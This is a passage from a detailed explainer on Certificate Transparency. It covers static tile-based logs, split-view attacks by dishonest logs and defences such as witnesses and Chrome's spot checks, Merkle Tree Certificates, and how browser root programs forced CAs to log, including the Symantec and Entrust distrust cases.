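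Anyone who has an SCT can check whether the log added the certificate as promised by requesting an inclusion proof after the merge delay has passed. If the log can't provide one, its signature on the SCT is evidence that it broke the promise. Browsers see the most SCTs, but a browser that asked about each certificate would reveal to the log which sites its user visits. Laurie and colleagues suggested that browsers could ask a trusted third party, or request proofs for a batch of certificates.

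### Why the original logs became expensive

RFC 6962 requires a log's server to answer many kinds of queries. A reader can request any range of entries, or send a certificate's hash to get its inclusion proof. The server has to look up or compute each answer, so operators kept the entries in large databases on fast machines.

Logs had become much more expensive to run. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt reports in Aas (2025), *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, that each of its logs occupied between 7 and 10 terabytes and that its annual cloud bill for all of them was approaching seven figures. One test log had failed when it reached the database software's 16-terabyte limit. Let's Encrypt alone now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013.

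Much of the load came from readers. Cloudflare's Nimbus2025 log handled about 33 million read requests a day, against 6 million submissions. When readers overloaded the logs, operators limited how fast anyone could download, which delayed the monitors that were supposed to find false certificates quickly. Many readers were not using the logs for security checks. The proposal *The names tiles Static CT API extension* describes two new programs that collected domain names from the logs without verifying the signed tree head or the presence of the entries in the tree. By the proposal's guess, such programs account for a large part of all reading, possibly most of it.

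Running a log was also risky. If a log accepts certificates faster than it can add them, it can miss the deadline set by the merge delay, and a browser maker may then stop trusting it. Several important logs missed this deadline, and Cloudflare's own logs had a long outage in November 2023 when their data centre lost power. A single bit flipped by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray has also disqualified a log, because the resulting root no longer matched the entries. In 2025, Cloudflare counted only six organisations that ran logs, including itself.

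Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires operators to divide logs by certificate expiry date to limit their size. One log might accept only certificates that expire in the first half of 2027, and the operator can close it once they have all expired. So an append-only log isn't necessarily permanent, and an investigator who wants old certificates may have to rely on copies that others have kept.

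### Logs made of files

In March 2024 the software engineer Filippo Valsorda, working with Let's Encrypt, released Sunlight, log software with a cheaper design, described in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024). Sunlight's method of publishing a log became a separate specification, C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API*, which any log software can follow.

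A static log publishes its tree as a set of files, called tiles, which readers use to work out answers about the tree themselves instead of querying the log. A full tile holds 256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. Tiles at the bottom level hold the hashes of log entries. Each hash in a tile one level up summarises a full tile below it, so one tile covers eight levels of the tree, and readers can recompute the levels in between.

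The specification's example is a log with 70,000 entries. Its bottom level has 273 full tiles and a partial one with 112 hashes. The next level has one full tile and a partial one with 17 hashes, and the level above has a single hash. The certificates go into matching files of up to 256 entries.

A full tile never changes, so the operator can put it in ordinary online storage and let caches around the world serve copies. Only the signed tree head, which the specification calls a checkpoint, changes often. The log also saves space by storing each CA's intermediate certificate once instead of repeating it for every website.

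Static logs cost far less to run. Valsorda estimated that accepting submissions would cost less than $5,000 a year in the cloud, excluding bandwidth for readers. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that Tuscolo, a static log from a company affiliated with Valsorda, costs about $10,000 a year to run. Let's Encrypt's bill is not directly comparable, because it covered several heavily used logs. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by the log-monitoring company MerkleMap, disputes that the old design was to blame for the high costs. MerkleMap says it keeps more than 18 billion certificates in one conventional database for far less than a seven-figure sum. Its figure shows that storage need not be so expensive, but a private database does not have to meet a public log's obligations to CAs and browsers.

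A static log returns an SCT only after it has given the certificate a place in the tree, and the SCT includes that position. In Valsorda's software this takes about 0.7 seconds on average. Chrome allows static logs a merge delay of at most one minute. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, explains that the limit isn't zero because a log could assign a position and publish the entry slightly later. Browsers still check only a signature, so a dishonest log could still break its promise to include the certificate. But a checker can now use the position to fetch the right tile, and because each tile covers up to 256 entries, the request reveals less about which certificate prompted it.

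### What monitors gained and lost

Monitors can download static logs faster. Valsorda expected a monitor with a fast connection to be able to copy a whole log in a couple of hours, with no limits on downloads. But monitors had to write new software and take over work that the log's server used to do. They can no longer send a certificate's hash to the log and get back its inclusion proof, a loss that MerkleMap considers fundamental. Anyone who knows the certificate's position in the log can build the proof from tiles, but in a log of a billion entries this means downloading more than 20 kilobytes, compared with 960 bytes for a ready-made proof. The difference hardly matters to a monitor that downloads the entire log anyway, but it matters more to someone who wants to check a single certificate and now needs its SCT to find that position.

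The first version of the design had a more serious flaw. To save space, static logs did not record which intermediate certificates had come with each submission, so monitors would have had to reconstruct the chain from a general collection. Because programs differ in how they match certificates, a monitor could arrive at a different chain from the one the log had checked, which would have made it harder to hold the right CA responsible. Andrew Ayer, who works on the monitor run by the company SSLMate, found the flaw while adapting his software. In June 2024, Valsorda changed the format to store a 32-byte fingerprint of each certificate in the chain. Ayer then wrote a program that translates a static log back into the old format, which he found straightforward.

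Ayer's monitor had already detected a smaller error four days after the launch. At least ten of the new logs had signed a row of zeros as the root of an empty tree, instead of the hash of an empty string, which the standard requires. No certificate was at risk, but operators who wanted browsers to accept their logs would have to start again with new keys.

Laurie welcomed the design but raised a different concern in the same discussion. A Sunlight log runs on a single server, so it may be unable to accept new certificates more often than a log spread across several machines. Valsorda replied that CAs could use other logs in the meantime, and that cheaper logs should mean more of them. CAs can only switch if the logs don't all fail at once. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt acknowledged that his organisation's logs, DigiCert's and TrustAsia's all appeared to run on Amazon's cloud, although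 this was already true before the new design.

### How far the move has gone

In March 2025, Chrome began accepting SCTs from static logs, provided each certificate also had an SCT from a log of the old type. This requirement gave monitors time to adapt, since those that couldn't read static logs would otherwise have missed certificates recorded only there. DeBlasio hoped to drop the requirement as early as October 2025, and Chrome's team later opened a public discussion about doing so.

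Let's Encrypt moved fastest, and stopped accepting certificates into its old logs, named Oak, at the end of November 2025. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would close the last of them after the end of February, leaving its two static logs, Sycamore and Willow.

Other operators have been slower. DeBlasio's *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025) led to a list of 13 logs that Chrome expected to have ready for certificates expiring in 2027, including most of those issued in late 2026. At least five of the 13 are static: Sycamore, Willow, Tuscolo, and two from IPng Networks, a small newcomer. In July 2026, Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Google 'Argon2026h1' log* still listed that log under the old interface. TrustAsia began publishing static files alongside the old interface of its existing logs in May 2026, according to the discussion in Yang (2026), *Optimizing RFC 6962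 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency Based on the Static CT API Format*.

The IETF formally replaced RFC 6962 with *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* in December 2021, but Chrome's log policy names only RFC 6962 and the static specification. Chrome committed to accepting new RFC 6962 logs through at least 2026, and had set no date for ending support when it announced this.

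## How can outsiders tell if the log itself is lying?

Certificate Transparency lets outsiders check on CAs, but log operators can also deceive. An operator who signs an SCT for a false certificate but never adds the certificate to the tree risks exposure as soon as anyone asks for an inclusion proof. The operator can avoid this with a split view, which Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* describes as a way to hide data. The operator shows the victim a second tree that contains the certificate, and can therefore provide a valid inclusion proof.

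### One log, two histories

Suppose a log has two entries, and a bank's customer and a monitor have both saved its root, h(1-2). The log's operator is helping someone who has F, a false certificate for the bank. The operator then builds two trees with four entries each. The public tree ends with entry 4, an ordinary certificate, and the customer's tree ends with F instead.

```
public root     = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1-2) || h(3-4))
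customer's root = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1-2) || h(3-F))
```

The operator signs both roots. When the customer's software asks for proof that F is in the log, the operator supplies h(3) and h(1-2), and the software computes:

```
h(3-F) = SHA-256(0x01 || h(3)   || h(F))
root   = SHA-256(0x01 || h(1-2) || h(3-F))
```

The result matches the signed root. For a consistency proof, the operator supplies h(3-F), which combines with the saved h(1-2) to give the same root. The monitor runs the same check with h(3-4), which also passes. Both sets of proofs are valid because each links some hashes to a root. Neither party knows that there are two roots.

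The operator has to keep up the deception indefinitely, because the customer's saved root will never be consistent with the public tree. On every later visit, the operator must recognise the customer and answer from the second tree.

If the customer and the monitor compare their signed statements, they will find that both describe a log with four entries but give different roots. An append-only log has only one root at any given size, so the two signed statements prove that the operator broke the rules. Anyone with the log's public key can verify this without trusting the customer or the monitor.

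The proof takes one more step if the two trees differ in size. Suppose the public log has grown to six entries. The monitor, which has downloaded them all, can show that h(1-4) and h(5-6) combine to give the signed root for six. This commits the operator to h(1-4) as the root for four entries, but the customer has a different signed root for four entries.

An SCT for a certificate that never reached any tree is harder to use as evidence. The operator can blame an outage for the missing inclusion proof. But someone who has a full copy of the log and a root that the operator signed after the deadline can show that the certificate isn't there.

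### SCTs from several logs

The most widely used protection is to require promises (SCTs) from more than one log. Apple, for example, began requiring SCTs from different operators for certificates issued from 21 April 2021, citing an "inherent risk" in letting every SCT come from a single operator. An attacker who controls a CA and one log must also submit the false certificate to a log run by someone else, and if that operator is honest, the certificate becomes public.

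This arrangement limits the harm a dishonest log can do, but it doesn't reveal that the log is dishonest. It doesn't reduce users' privacy. Each extra SCT adds a signature to every connection, and the CA has to wait for several logs to respond.

Log operators are also less separate from the CAs than the design suggests. Of the eight log operators that Acer (2025) thanks in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, five (DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia) also run CAs. A deep enough break-in at one of these five could give an intruder both a CA and a log, leaving only one more log to compromise.

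### Gossip

The designers of CT expected users' software to compare tree heads, a process known as gossip. Engineers at the IETF later worked on a protocol in which browsers would return the SCTs and tree heads they had seen to websites, which would pass them on to auditors. In the example above, the customer's browser would eventually have passed on the second root, giving an auditor the evidence to prove the log's misconduct. No major browser adopted the protocol.

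Privacy was one obstacle to gossip, because an SCT reveals which site someone visited, and even a tree head can identify a person if the log's operator has given it to nobody else. Gossip is also slow, so it may expose an attack only after the damage is done, and an attacker who controls the victim's network can block the messages. According to Valsorda's slides, gossip also doesn't work to protect against "system compromise". This is presumably because a computer can't be relied on to report anything once an attacker has used a false log entry to install malicious software on it.

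### Chrome's spot checks

Chrome instead checks a small random sample of the SCTs its users receive against Google's own copies of the logs. If a user has chosen to share extra security data with Google, Chrome sends the sampled certificate and its SCTs directly. For most other users, it sends only the first part of a hash that identifies the log entry. Google returns every hash it knows of that starts the same way, and Chrome reports the certificate if the full hash isn't among them.

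The partial hash hides the site among many others. If the browser sent 20 bits, for example, each of the roughly one million possible values would match about 2,000 of two billion certificates. But a report sent after a failed lookup reveals the site to Google.

Sampling detects mass attacks well but often misses targeted ones. Suppose Chrome checks one connection in 10,000. If each of the 298,140 addresses in DigiNotar's records had made one connection with Chrome, the browser would have checked about 30 of them and almost certainly at least one. A dissident who makes 100 connections to a false site has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering even one check.

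The checks also depend on Google, which runs some of the logs it checks. The checks were still in use in October 2025, when Acer listed SCT auditing among the sources of incident reports.

### Witnesses

Witnesses try to stop a split view before anyone relies on it. A witness is an independent party that stores the size and root of the last tree it saw. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one. It does not sign a tree that conflicts with one it has already signed. Software that relies on the log rejects any root without enough witnesses' signatures.

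The number of signatures software should require depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose it requires signatures from m of n witnesses. The operator then needs 2m signatures to get two conflicting trees accepted. Each honest witness provides at most one, and each dishonest witness can provide two, so the operator needs at least 2m − n dishonest witnesses. If the rule is four out of five, three must be dishonest, and if it is three out of five, one is enough. If it is two out of five, the operator needs none, because it can show one tree to two of the witnesses and the other tree to the rest.

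Witnesses take few resources to run because they store only a few bytes for each log, and they receive no information about who visits which site. But the log has to wait for their replies, and a root can't be used if too many witnesses are offline. Witnesses also don't keep the entries, so an operator could get signatures on a consistent tree and then refuse to show anyone its contents.

Browsers don't require witnesses' signatures on CT logs, but some smaller systems, such as the software-signing log Sigsum, use witnesses. Valsorda calls the network of witnesses the part of a transparency system "you can't build alone", because it works only if the witnesses are independent of the log and stay reliable for years.

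### Logs that have failed

Browser makers monitor the logs. According to Acer, Chrome's monitor checks that each log is available, that certificates appear in it and that its successive trees are consistent. Chrome's engineers try to respond to a problem within 24 hours. They discuss it on a public mailing list and may retire the log after working out which websites this would affect. Apple also bars logs from presenting conflicting views, and requires 99 per cent uptime. These checks catch faults visible to everyone, but a careful attacker would show Google and Apple the correct tree and show the false one only to its victims.

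Three failures show what has gone wrong in practice.

- **A missed deadline.** In November 2016, Google's Aviator log fell behind during a surge of submissions and added some certificates after its 24-hour limit. There was no sign that anyone had exploited the delay. Google nevertheless froze the log, which took no more certificates.
- **An exposed key.** In May 2020, an intruder got into the servers behind DigiCert's CT2 log through a newly published flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert announced that the log's signing key might have been exposed, though it thought the intruder hadn't noticed the key and had been using the machines for something else. Browsers stopped accepting new SCTs from the log. A thief with the key could have backdated an SCT to before the break-in, so the requirement for a second log still mattered.
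- **A corrupted entry.** In mid-2021, monitors found that the entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log no longer produced its signed root. A single bit was wrong in the hash of one entry out of more than 65 million, probably because of a hardware error. DigiCert couldn't correct the hash, because it had already signed a root that depended on the wrong value. It had to close the log to new certificates and set up a replacement.

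The Yeti failure shows why cryptographic checks can't distinguish accidents from deceit. A hardware error and a deliberate change both leave a signed root that doesn't match the entries. To tell them apart, investigators must ask whether the mismatch hid a certificate and whether anyone gained from it. In the Yeti case, the certificate was intact and public.

No trusted log is publicly known to have deliberately shown a victim a false history. This is only moderately reassuring, because for years browsers accepted SCTs without anyone checking that the certificates had been added to the logs as promised, and even now a targeted attack might leave its only evidence on the victim's computer. But most attackers have easier options, since this attack requires a false certificate and the help of at least two logs, and risks leaving signed proof of the fraud.

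### Certificates built from the log

Work is under way to replace SCTs on the web with something closer to the witness system. Valsorda's slides describe a signature that combines an inclusion proof, a signed root, and signatures on that root from enough witnesses. Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) apply the same idea to websites.

The main reason for the change is that signatures that can withstand quantum computers are large. An ordinary signature can be as small as 64 bytes. A signature made with ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements, is 2,420 bytes, according to the IETF's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Two SCTs and the CA's signature on the certificate would then take 7,260 bytes. Let's Encrypt (2026) puts the total for a connection well above 10 kilobytes, enough to slow connections down and make some fail.

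In CT, a CA signs a certificate and then sends it to someone else's log, whereas with MTCs the CA issues a certificate by adding an entry to its own log. In the draft's May 2026 version, issuance works as follows.

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, as it does now.
2. It adds an entry to its log with the domain name, the dates and a hash of the website's public key. Nobody else can add entries.
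3. It signs the new root, and also the top hash of one or two smaller trees, called subtrees, that cover the latest entries. By signing, it takes responsibility for every entry underneath.
4. It sends the new state to other organisations, called cosigners. They check that the log has only grown, and add their own signatures.
5. It gives the website a certificate made up of the entry's contents, the full public key, an inclusion proof and the signatures.

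A cosigner can be a witness, which checks only consistency, or a mirror, which also keeps and publishes a copy of the entries. Benjamin and colleagues let each browser maker decide which cosigners to trust and how many signatures to require.

One set of signatures covers every certificate in the batch, but each website must still send the whole set to its visitors. The draft therefore includes a smaller certificate for up-to-date browsers. Every hour or so, the CA marks a point in its log as a landmark. Browser makers distribute the hashes for recent landmarks in the background, after checking that they agree with what the cosigners have seen. The website then only has to send an inclusion proof that leads to one of these hashes, with no signatures from the CA or the cosigners.

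Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a large CA whose certificates last seven days would issue about 4.4 million certificates an hour. An inclusion proof for one certificate in an hour's batch takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. The browser has to store up to 338 hashes for that CA, about 11 kilobytes. A new certificate can't use this method until the next landmark reaches browsers, so websites also need the larger kind of certificate.

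### How trust changes

| | Certificate Transparency | Merkle Tree Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the log | Log operators, several of which are also CAs | The CA that issues the certificates |
| What the browser receives | Promises to add the certificate to logs | Proof that the entry is in a tree that cosigners have checked |
| What an attacker needs to hide a false certificate | Control of a CA and of enough logs | Control of a CA and of enough cosigners |
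| What monitors must read | Every log, with many duplicates | Each CA's log once, from the CA or a mirror |

With Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), a browser that requires cosignatures can't accept a certificate until its entry is in a tree that the cosigners have seen. If the cosigners are honest mirrors, they already have a copy of the entry by then. MTCs therefore remove the merge delay, during which a false certificate could work without appearing in any log. They also remove the need to audit SCTs, which are logs' promises to add certificates.

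Cosigners make it reasonable to let the CA run the log that is supposed to keep it honest. A browser that accepted the CA's signature alone would lose that protection. Even with cosigners, a split view is possible if the rules are too loose. Benjamin and colleagues warn that if browsers accept any one of three cosigners, a dishonest CA could show each cosigner a different tree. Monitors should therefore compare the trees signed by each of the three. The formula for witnesses gives the same result, since an attacker needs no dishonest cosigners when m = 1 and n = 3.

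A CA can also hide more if browsers require only witnesses, not mirrors. It can log a false certificate, get its tree signed and refuse to publish the entry, perhaps by faking an outage. Monitors would see that an entry was missing at a particular position but couldn't read it. Mirrors cost more to run and may take longer to sign, but an honest mirror won't sign for an entry it hasn't received.

An MTC's serial number comes from its position in the log, so browsers can block a range of positions without knowing what the certificates there contain, even if some entries are missing. With MTCs, DigiNotar's missing serial numbers would have mattered much less, because browsers could have blocked everything added to the log after the break-in began.

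The new system also keeps less information. Logs will hold only hashes of public keys, so researchers looking for weak keys will have to collect the keys elsewhere. CAs and mirrors may also delete old entries some time after they expire. With a retention period of six months, the draft's example, a new monitor might see only the last six months of a domain's history.

### Plans as of late 2026

The design isn't final, but the main companies are going ahead with it. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists version 08 of the draft, dated 1 November 2026, as a working group document.

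Chrome has been testing MTCs on live connections with Cloudflare. According to DigiCert (2026), Google's three-phase plan includes a new quantum-resistant root store by late 2027. For now, Chrome doesn't plan to add conventional certificates with post-quantum signatures to its existing root store, according to SecurityBrief. A CA that wants Chrome to accept its post-quantum certificates will therefore have to adopt MTCs.

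*Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple committed to MTCs for websites in September 2026, with a three-cosignature rule and a seven-day validity rule. The protection from three signatures depends on how many cosigners Apple accepts and whether the CA's own signature counts. If three outside cosigners must sign, a split view requires one dishonest cosigner when Apple accepts five, and none when Apple accepts six. Three ML-DSA-44 signatures total 7,260 bytes, as much as the two SCTs and CA signature they would replace, so most of the size saving depends on landmarks.

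Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to develop an MTC authority through the end of 2027. The work runs from standards and staging tests to a full production launch. According to Transparency.dev, Google's TrustFabric team is adding support for CAs' logs to Tessera, its log software, and providing infrastructure for mirrors.

Cloudflare plans to become a CA that supports MTCs at scale, according to its *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare wants to reduce the web's dependence on a few dominant CAs. Its applications to the Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla root programs were all pending at the end of September. On 4 December, GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its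 post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported that the company aimed to be ready to issue MTCs by the end of March 2027.

Cloudflare's CA will also issue conventional certificates, because older devices can't use the new kind. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* points out that the web will then have two issuance platforms. The older one will still need CT logs, SCTs and the checks on them.

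## What made certificate authorities submit to public logging?

Logging exposes a CA's mistakes, and most of the people it protects are not the CA's customers. Google gave CAs a commercial reason to log anyway when Chrome began to reject unlogged certificates, because few website owners will pay for a certificate that fails in the most widely used browser. Apple and Mozilla later adopted the same policy. Any log of decisions about AI systems would need an enforcer with similar leverage.

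### Ten years of browser rules

Google started with extended-validation (EV) certificates, which are expensive and require the CA to check the legal identity of the website's owner. Browsers used to show the owner's name in green beside the address. In January 2015, Chrome stopped showing the name for new EV certificates without SCTs. The website still loaded, so a log failure could not take it offline, but its owner lost the feature that justified the certificate's price. Apple also started with EV certificates, in 2017 with iOS 11. According to *Continued Operation of Logs with Planned Turn Down Dates* (Basile, 2019), an EV certificate without SCTs could still pass Apple's checks but lost its EV status, which some important Apple services needed to connect.

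Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, was the first that had to log all its new certificates. It had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission, and Google responded by requiring SCTs for every certificate that Symantec issued from 1 June 2016.

Google planned to extend the rule to all CAs in October 2017, then gave them six more months. According to Chrome's page on CT, every publicly trusted website certificate issued after 30 April 2018 must support CT. Apple's rule covers certificates issued after 15 October 2018. DigiCert's *Apple Announces Certificate Transparency Requirement* (2018) notes that Apple's rule applies throughout macOS and iOS, so it also protects connections that apps make in the background.

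Mozilla began enforcing CT in February 2025, with version 135 of Firefox for desktop computers, almost seven years after Chrome. In the interim, an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users but not against Chrome users. Firefox recognises the logs on Google's list, and Mozilla directs log operators to apply through Google's programme, though Mozilla may still disqualify a log (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

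### What Chrome and Apple require now

The number of SCTs a certificate needs depends on how long it lasts. The rules below apply to SCTs embedded in the certificate, which is the usual arrangement. Chrome's rules come from the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, and Apple's come from the policy it announced in 2021.

| Certificate lifetime | SCTs from different logs | Chrome's rule on operators | Apple's rule on operators |
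|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 days | 2 | At least two operators | Only one SCT per operator counts |
| More than 180 days | 3 | At least two operators | Only two SCTs per operator count |

Both rules on operators prevent a certificate from being accepted with SCTs from only one organisation. Both companies also require at least one SCT from a log that they still accept when the user connects. The others may come from logs that have since been retired, so closing one log doesn't break every certificate that relied on it.

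Chrome used to require an SCT from a log run by Google, which made every CA dependent on Google's servers. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 would instead need SCTs from logs run by at least two different operators.

Chrome also stops enforcing CT if it has received neither a new list of logs, which Google publishes daily, nor a software update for 70 days. This prevents an old browser from rejecting good certificates because its list lacks the newer logs. In principle, an attacker who could block a victim's updates for that long could then use an unlogged certificate. An administrator can turn off the check on an organisation's computers.

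### Websites that stopped loading

At the end of 2025, many website owners found out that browsers enforced the check. CAs had begun to issue certificates that expired in 2027, and these had to go into new logs. Two of the new logs, run by DigiCert, were missing from Apple's list. Two others, run by Google, had joined Chrome's list 40 days late because someone had set a timer to 70 days instead of 30.

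Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, names 16 CAs that relied on these logs anyway. He found them by searching his company's 51-terabyte copy of the CT logs. A certificate that needed an SCT from one of the DigiCert logs failed on every Apple device, while one that needed an SCT from a Google log failed in some out-of-date copies of other browsers. A week after his first public warning, only five of the 16 CAs had fixed their systems. In January 2026, a reader told him that a relative's business website, hosted by GoDaddy, was producing warnings in Safari. Its certificate dated from 22 December and contained an SCT from one of the two DigiCert logs.

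The browsers rejected these websites' certificates because the SCTs came from the wrong logs. Nobody had attacked the websites, and the CAs had submitted the certificates to public logs. CAs could have avoided the rejections by using only logs marked "usable" on both Apple's and Chrome's lists. But Hardenize had already complained in *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* that having separate policies and lists made compliance harder.

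Such failures have recurred, as in March 2023, when a log run by the CA Sectigo signed SCTs with the wrong key for 20 hours. *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)*, a collection of posts from Ayer's company, SSLMate, describes how 12 CAs copied the bad SCTs into certificates without checking the signatures. Those CAs sent the log 153,694 precertificates during the incident. Websites hosted by Cloudflare kept working, because Cloudflare had noticed the shortage of valid SCTs and obtained more from other logs.

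### From a technical check to a duty

A CA with too few valid SCTs in its certificates disappointed its customers, but until 2026 it usually broke no rule of the root programs. Google Chrome does not treat a certificate that fails the CT policy as misissued; it "will simply fail to validate". The distinction matters because a breach of a root program's rules obliges the CA to publish an incident report and answer questions about it. (GoDaddy did file a report, *Precertificates incorrectly logged to DigiCert SCT Logs*, on an incident of May 2025 in which 5,079 of its precertificates went to logs that could not provide SCTs acceptable to Apple.)

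In December 2025 this led to an argument on Mozilla's mailing list, in a thread Ayer started called *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (Ayer, 2025). Jeremy Rowley doubted that any browser maker strictly required logging, since a CA might have customers who didn't need their certificates to work in browsers. Ayer answered that the CAs in question had plainly meant to issue working certificates, because every one contained SCTs. He thought a botched attempt should count as a violation, and Rowley agreed. Rob Stradling argued that SCTs copied into certificates in the wrong format already violated the Baseline Requirements.

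Two months later, Google made logging a condition of membership in Chrome's root program. Since 15 June 2026, CAs must submit every precertificate to at least one log that Chrome recognises before they issue the certificate. Google recommends, but does not require, that they also log the final certificate within 24 hours. Read literally, the rule would not cover certificates issued without a precertificate, though browsers would still reject them unless they came with SCTs from elsewhere.

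DigiCert (2026) interprets the rule more broadly, as a requirement to log both precertificates and final certificates. On 1 June it removed the settings that let customers keep certificates out of the logs, and it now logs even its test certificates. Some customers had opted out because a domain name can reveal an unannounced brand or the layout of an internal network. DigiCert advises them to use a private CA, which browsers do not trust by default and Chrome's rule does not cover.

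The duty to report covers even very small breaches. The same version of Google's policy required each CA to state in its policy document that it follows Google's policy. Let's Encrypt forgot to add the statement in time and filed a public incident report about the omission in August 2026, as it announced in *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026).

### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

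A browser maker can reject a single certificate for lacking SCTs, or it can stop trusting the CA altogether. It needs the second option when a CA logs all its certificates but checks applicants badly. Symantec is the largest CA that browser makers have stopped trusting.

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com. Google had not asked for it. It was valid for one day and appeared in public logs because Chrome's EV rule, then nine months old, gave Symantec a reason to log it. Google's staff found it within days. Symantec explained that employees had created it during a test, and dismissed those employees.

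Symantec first reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's engineers searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again, and in October reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Outsiders had no way to check DigiNotar's count, but Google could use the logs to show that Symantec's was wrong. Symantec found most of the additional certificates only by searching its own records, because at that time it had to log only its EV certificates. Google then demanded an outside audit and an explanation of why Symantec had missed so many, and imposed the logging rule of June 2016.

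The second round began in January 2017, when Ayer found suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. Some were for example.com, a domain reserved for documentation, and its owner had not authorised them. Symantec traced the certificates to CrossCert, a South Korean partner it allowed to check applicants on its behalf. Further questions from Google and Mozilla revealed problems with the supervision and audits of four such partners.

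In March 2017, Google's Chrome team wrote that the number of suspect certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called Google's statements exaggerated and misleading, and said that only 127 certificates had been misissued and that they had harmed no one. Symantec was counting certificates it had identified as wrong, while Google was counting certificates from partners whose checks it no longer considered reliable. The logs could not settle this dispute, because a certificate looks the same in a log whether or not anyone carried out the checks behind it. The evidence about the partners came from audit reports and from Symantec's own answers, many of them given in public.

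Google could not remove Symantec at once, as it had DigiNotar, because Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates at the start of 2015, by Google's measurements. The final plan, settled in the summer of 2017, gave Symantec until December to hand over issuance to another CA's systems. Symantec chose to leave the business and agreed in August to sell its certificate operations to DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake in the merged company.

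Chrome 66, released in April 2018, rejected the certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Symantec had to log everything it issued. Chrome 70 rejected the remainder in October, so Chrome accepted the certificates that outsiders could inspect for longer. Mozilla postponed its own final step that autumn because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still had Symantec certificates.

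### Entrust, and a cut-off date that a CA cannot fake

The removal of Entrust in 2024 followed a similar pattern, though it involved no unauthorised certificates for famous domains. Google cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. In the best-known dispute that spring, Entrust was slow to stop issuing EV certificates that lacked a required field, and reluctant to revoke the more than 26,000 it had issued. Anyone could check the logged certificates and see that the field was missing, but the case for removal rested mostly on Entrust's conduct afterwards, which its incident reports on Mozilla's public bug tracker recorded. Entrust later sold this part of its business to Sectigo.

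SSLMate gives the cut-off dates as 11 November 2024 for Chrome and 30 November for Firefox. Certificates issued earlier would keep working until they expired, so website owners would not have to rush to replace them. Firefox relied on the start date written in the certificate. SSLMate considered this almost worthless as a security measure, because a CA can write any date it likes and Firefox did not yet require logging, which might have exposed backdating. Chrome instead uses the timestamps in the SCTs, which a CA could backdate only with a log operator's help or the log's key. CT therefore lets browser makers phase out a CA without trusting the dates it writes.

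A phase-out can work badly outside browsers. Copies of Mozilla's root list usually omit the cut-off dates. SSLMate found that most of the programs it surveyed would still accept new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones.

Neither Symantec nor Entrust was known to have lost control of its keys. Browser makers still act quickly when a CA does lose control. In October 2026, for example, Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* announced a block on certificates whose signing keys had been stolen.

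### By what right?

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, all American organisations, police CAs through their browsers' root stores, though nobody elected them to do so. A CA that loses its place in even one major root store can hardly sell certificates for public websites. CAs have votes in the CA/Browser Forum, and Google's policy states that no single organisation can grant exceptions to the forum's Baseline Requirements. But each root program can add stricter rules. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents*, a notice from the Czech research network, describes the forum as "primarily controlled by" these four organisations. The notice explained to CESNET's members why they had to replace their certificates within days, after CESNET's supplier had departed from the supplier's own written policy.

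Google's position is particularly awkward because it makes the leading browser, runs logs, decides which logs Chrome, Firefox and Edge accept, and owns a CA that competes with those it judges. It announced the CA in January 2017, two months before it proposed to distrust Symantec. Google's own certificates still depended on a Symantec root at the time. The plan for Symantec exempted the intermediate CAs that Google and Apple operated under Symantec roots. There was a technical case for the exemption, since both companies ran those CAs independently and had them audited. A rival could still reasonably ask who would have reviewed the decision if that case had been weaker.

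In the browser makers' defence, their users bear the harm from a bad CA and have no practical way to assess one. CAs apply to join root programs and know the terms. Much of the evidence is public, so critics can check whether a sanction fits the offence, and Symantec used the same forums to argue back. The record before 2015 also supports the browser makers. The CT standard had existed since 2013, but most CAs logged little until browsers made them.

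### The fight over Article 45

The European Union has challenged the browser makers' power through eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity. The regulation defines a qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which names the legal owner of a website and comes from a CA that a national authority supervises. Browser makers had little interest in QWACs. In June 2021, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 45 so that browsers would have to recognise them and display the owner's identity.

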